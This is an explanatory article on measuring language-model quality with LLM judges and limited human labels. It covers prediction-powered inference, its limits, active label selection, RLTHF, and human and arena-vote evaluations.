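A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still rank models badly. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used Llama 3 70B's answers to the MMLU exam questions as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was badly out of order. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but erred at random, kept the ranking almost intact. Random errors affect every model in much the same way, whereas systematic errors raise some scores and lower others. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by the same amount.

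Correcting an LLM judge for a known bias such as length can make its results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people gave longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79). Removing the effect of length therefore made it harder to find the best summaries. On another test, where people's choices did not favour length, the same correction helped. Researchers need human labels to tell whether the correction will help or harm.

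### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's overall bias without identifying its cause. Let s be 1 if a person prefers the student's answer and 0 if not, and let j be the judge's verdict on the same item. The judge labels a large set of N items, and both the judge and people label a random sample of n more. The estimated win rate is

(average of j over the N items) + (average of s − j over the n items)

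Any bias in the judge raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so it cancels. The variance of the estimate is

Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n

With tens of thousands of judge labels, the first part is negligible.

Suppose a judge gives a student a 62% win rate on a very large set of prompts, and people also label 200 items:

| | People prefer the student | People prefer the reference |
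|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the student | 84 | 36 |
| Judge prefers the reference | 24 | 56 |

On these 200 items the judge's win rate is 60% and the human one is 54%, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (54 − 60) = 56%. The judge's labels differ from the human ones on 30% of the items, so Var(s − j) is 0.30 − 0.06², or 0.296. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard error of √(0.296/200), or about 3.85 points. The estimate from the 200 human labels alone is more precise, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

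Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

(average of s over n) + λ × [(average of j over N) − (average of j over n)]

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(s, j) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(j)]

In the example, the covariance is 0.42 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.096 and Var(j) is 0.24, so the best weight is 0.4. The estimate becomes 54 + 0.4 × (62 − 60) = 54.8%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The simple correction is more precise than using human labels alone only when the best weight is above one half.

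If ρ is the correlation between s and j, the weighted version makes n human labels worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is 0.39, so the 200 labels are worth about 237. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, the extra 37 would have cost $48.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 61%, which includes 50%, so people may not prefer the student, although the judge's uncorrected 62% would have looked decisive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses this kind of variance calculation to choose the number of human labels before a study begins. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 54% from 50%, a study needs about 1,220 human labels without this judge, or 1,030 with it.

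### What can go wrong with the correction

The human labellers have to label a random sample of the items the judge scores. If they label only short conversations, the correction measures the judge's bias only on those. The bias can also differ between students, so each student needs its own human labels.

PPI corrects only the average, whereas contextual calibration estimates the bias separately for different kinds of item. PPI also corrects towards the preferences of the people who supplied the labels, so if 200 comparisons come from three colleagues, the result estimates how often those colleagues would prefer the student.

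Estimating the weight from a small sample adds error of its own. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out when this error outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed data, the weighted version beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds

1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold correlation is 0.07 with 200 labels but 0.24 with 20. These thresholds are only a guide because preference labels are not normally distributed, but a correlation of 0.39 is well above the threshold for 200 labels.

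Confidence intervals are a bigger problem with small samples. If a researcher uses the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone would, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The remedy is to split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

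### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the weighted version when people label a random sample and all the labels are yes or no. Beyond a certain point, more verdicts from the judge therefore add almost nothing. In the example, even unlimited verdicts would make the 200 human labels only as informative as 237.

Their main theorem covers the case where the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. It assumes

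0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ the evaluated model's true score

Under that condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the effective number of human labels can at most double. Comparing agreement with score makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In two-option classification, for instance, the judge's agreement is its accuracy.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 items and a judge is wrong on ten. The most useful judge catches all ten failures and marks ten successes as failures. Half its reported failures are real, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five failures and raises five false alarms, the factor drops to 1.25. If it misses all ten failures, it calls everything a success and is no help. As failures become rarer, the best case approaches two but never reaches it.

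A judge model adds much less to a human-labelled sample when it shares errors with the model it evaluates. If the judge repeats every mistake of a more accurate model in a two-option task, it approves all that model's wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge's labels then multiply the effective size of the human sample by at most 1.125, so 200 human labels are worth no more than 225.

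A judge can agree with people on most items even if its labels don't correlate with theirs. If people prefer a model's answers on 90% of items, a judge that prefers them on a random 90% of items agrees with people on 82% and has no bias, but its correlation with the human labels is zero.

In their experiments on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. These figures may be too high, because the researchers left out comparisons that the experts or GPT-4 had called a tie, and those are probably the hardest to predict.

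A newer judge is not necessarily better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge comparisons in which people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview's answers about 76% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68.3% of the time. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the theorem's condition holds, and the largest factor compatible with them is about 1.34.

### Close contests and human disagreement

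The worked example does not meet the theorem's condition, because the judge's agreement of 70% is higher than the student's win rate of 54%. This will be common when two models are about equally good. The general formula still applies, and it often gives a smaller saving than the theorem allows. If people and the judge each prefer the student half the time, ρ is (2 × agreement) − 1, the same as Cohen's kappa:

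| Agreement with a person | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 238 |
| 75% | 267 |
| 80% | 312 |
| 85% | 392 |
| 90% | 556 |

Human inconsistency limits which factors in this table a judge can reach. The ideal judge would give the exact share of people who prefer each answer. In a close contest, its squared correlation with one person's labels equals the kappa between two people, so the largest possible factor is 1 / (1 − kappa). InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.46 and a maximum factor of 1.85. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed 63% of the time, which gives a maximum of 1.35. Better language models cannot raise these limits, because they come from unpredictable differences between people.

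### When larger savings are possible

A judge that is clearly better at its task than the evaluated model can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theorem's limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A frontier model could plausibly reach this level when checking a small student model's arithmetic, but probably not when predicting which of two polite replies a person will like.

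Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helps a little. With Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The factor stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

A researcher can also overcome the limit by assuming a bound on the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. If a researcher can safely say that the judge approves no more than 10% of bad answers, PPI does not use that information. But a bound taken from an earlier student may not hold for a new one, which would bias the estimate.

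### Which items should people label?

A random sample gives easy items the same chance of selection as hard ones. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) instead gives items a higher chance when the model is uncertain about them. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each human correction by the item's chance of selection, so a correction to an item with a 10% chance counts ten times. In the paper's experiments, this required over 80% fewer labels than standard methods.

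Savings on preference data may be much smaller. Suppose a judge is confident about half the items, and disagrees with people on 10% of those and 50% of the rest. The best plan is to label the uncertain items about 2.2 times as often as the others, but that cuts the variance of the simple correction by only about 13%. Large savings require a judge that almost always agrees with people when it is confident.

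*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes finding the uncertain items either by asking the model how confident it is or by training a small program to predict its errors. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) combines the model's stated confidence with human labels and reports that estimates from model labels alone were invalid.

Leaving out the reweighting would undo the benefit. If half the items are uncertain and half are confident, and a judge overrates the student by ten points on the uncertain items and two on the confident ones, the right correction is six points. Someone who labelled only the uncertain items would subtract ten. Leaderboards have a similar problem when they request more votes on close pairs of models, because earlier votes then determine which comparisons people see. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected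 Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of PPI for this case.

Choosing items for a training set is a different task because the goal is better labels rather than an unbiased average. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues train a program to predict how well a reward model will perform when trained on a given mixture of human and model labels, then search for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The pairs that benefited most from human labels included prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

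*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for likely labelling mistakes instead. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. The pairs at the bottom of the ranking are those where the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. The method reverses the labels of the very lowest pairs and sends the next lowest to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs and those near the top, and repeats the process. Skywork's human-guided labelling also focused on pairs similar to those that were difficult for its reward model.

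Xu and colleagues report that they matched full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels on Anthropic's HH data and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. For a dataset the size of the summary comparisons, that would cut the cost of human labels from $84,000 to between $5,000 and $6,000.

The method is most vulnerable to mistakes that the language model makes consistently. If the model always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and pairs with the wrong label can end up near the top of the ranking. People check the top by labelling less than 0.1% of the dataset, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. This would reveal a model that had badly misunderstood the task, but might miss one that was wrong on 5% of the pairs that were easy for it. Researchers who route pairs this way should also have people label a separate random sample, because the routed pairs can't show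 how accurate the whole dataset is.

### Blind comparison by people

The most direct way to test whether people prefer one student model to another is to show them both models' answers in random order, without saying which model wrote which. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeAlign*, built such a test to check gains measured by model judges. They trained their student models on 210,000 synthetic preference pairs in the humanities and social sciences, where few questions have an answer key.

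Agreement with human raters was not enough to rule out bias in the project's scores. Qwen3 30B wrote part of the data and also scored it. When 20 people rated more than 400 of the generated texts, the model's scores matched the human majority 86% of the time. Peng and colleagues still suspect the model overrated its own writing when comparing it with web documents.

Blind comparison by people removes the judge model but not human biases. People may reward length, and they can miss factual errors that sound plausible. Their comparisons are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable, whereas a researcher can rerun an open-weight judge years later.

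### Votes from users

Live votes come from many more people, who ask their own questions. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with nine reward models and collected 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1216 and the original model 1178, which corresponds to the copy winning about 55% of the time against the original. The copies trained with two Skywork reward models scored 1176 and 1173, no better than the original, even though those reward models had done very well on RewardBench.

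A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these votes better than its accuracy at picking correct answers did. The best predictor was accuracy on the kinds of prompt where the reward model was weakest, with a correlation of about 0.8. Frick and colleagues suggest that a student can exploit any such weakness during training. The exact correlation is uncertain, though, because there were only nine reward models.

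The voters choose to visit the site, and their prompts may differ from those in a withheld dataset. Voters also respond to style. On hard prompts, a baseline based only on answer length matched their choices 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model did. Votes can therefore show that users like a student's answers, but not that the answers are correct.

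### Tasks with verifiable answers

The same length baseline averaged only 46% accuracy at picking the correct answer on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. A program can score these tasks, so the result doesn't depend on a model judge's bias or a human voter's taste.

Someone still has to make sure the answer key is right. Experts helped write more than 100 question templates about patterns in data over time for TimeSeriesExam, part of *TimeSeriesExamAgent* by Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026). The program first picks which option will be correct, then generates data to match, so the answer is known from the start. For a question about whether a series has a stable average, for example, it generates a series that does or one that doesn't.

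The automated version of the test again relies on language models. One writes the templates, for about nine cents each, and another checks their content. The program also discards templates on which weaker models beat stronger ones. This removes faulty questions but may also remove valid ones that contradict the expected ranking.

Verifiable tasks can show that training on a substitute dataset has made a student model worse at mathematics or at following exact instructions. They don't measure most of the qualities that preference data is used to teach, such as clear explanations, reasonable refusals and tactful advice.
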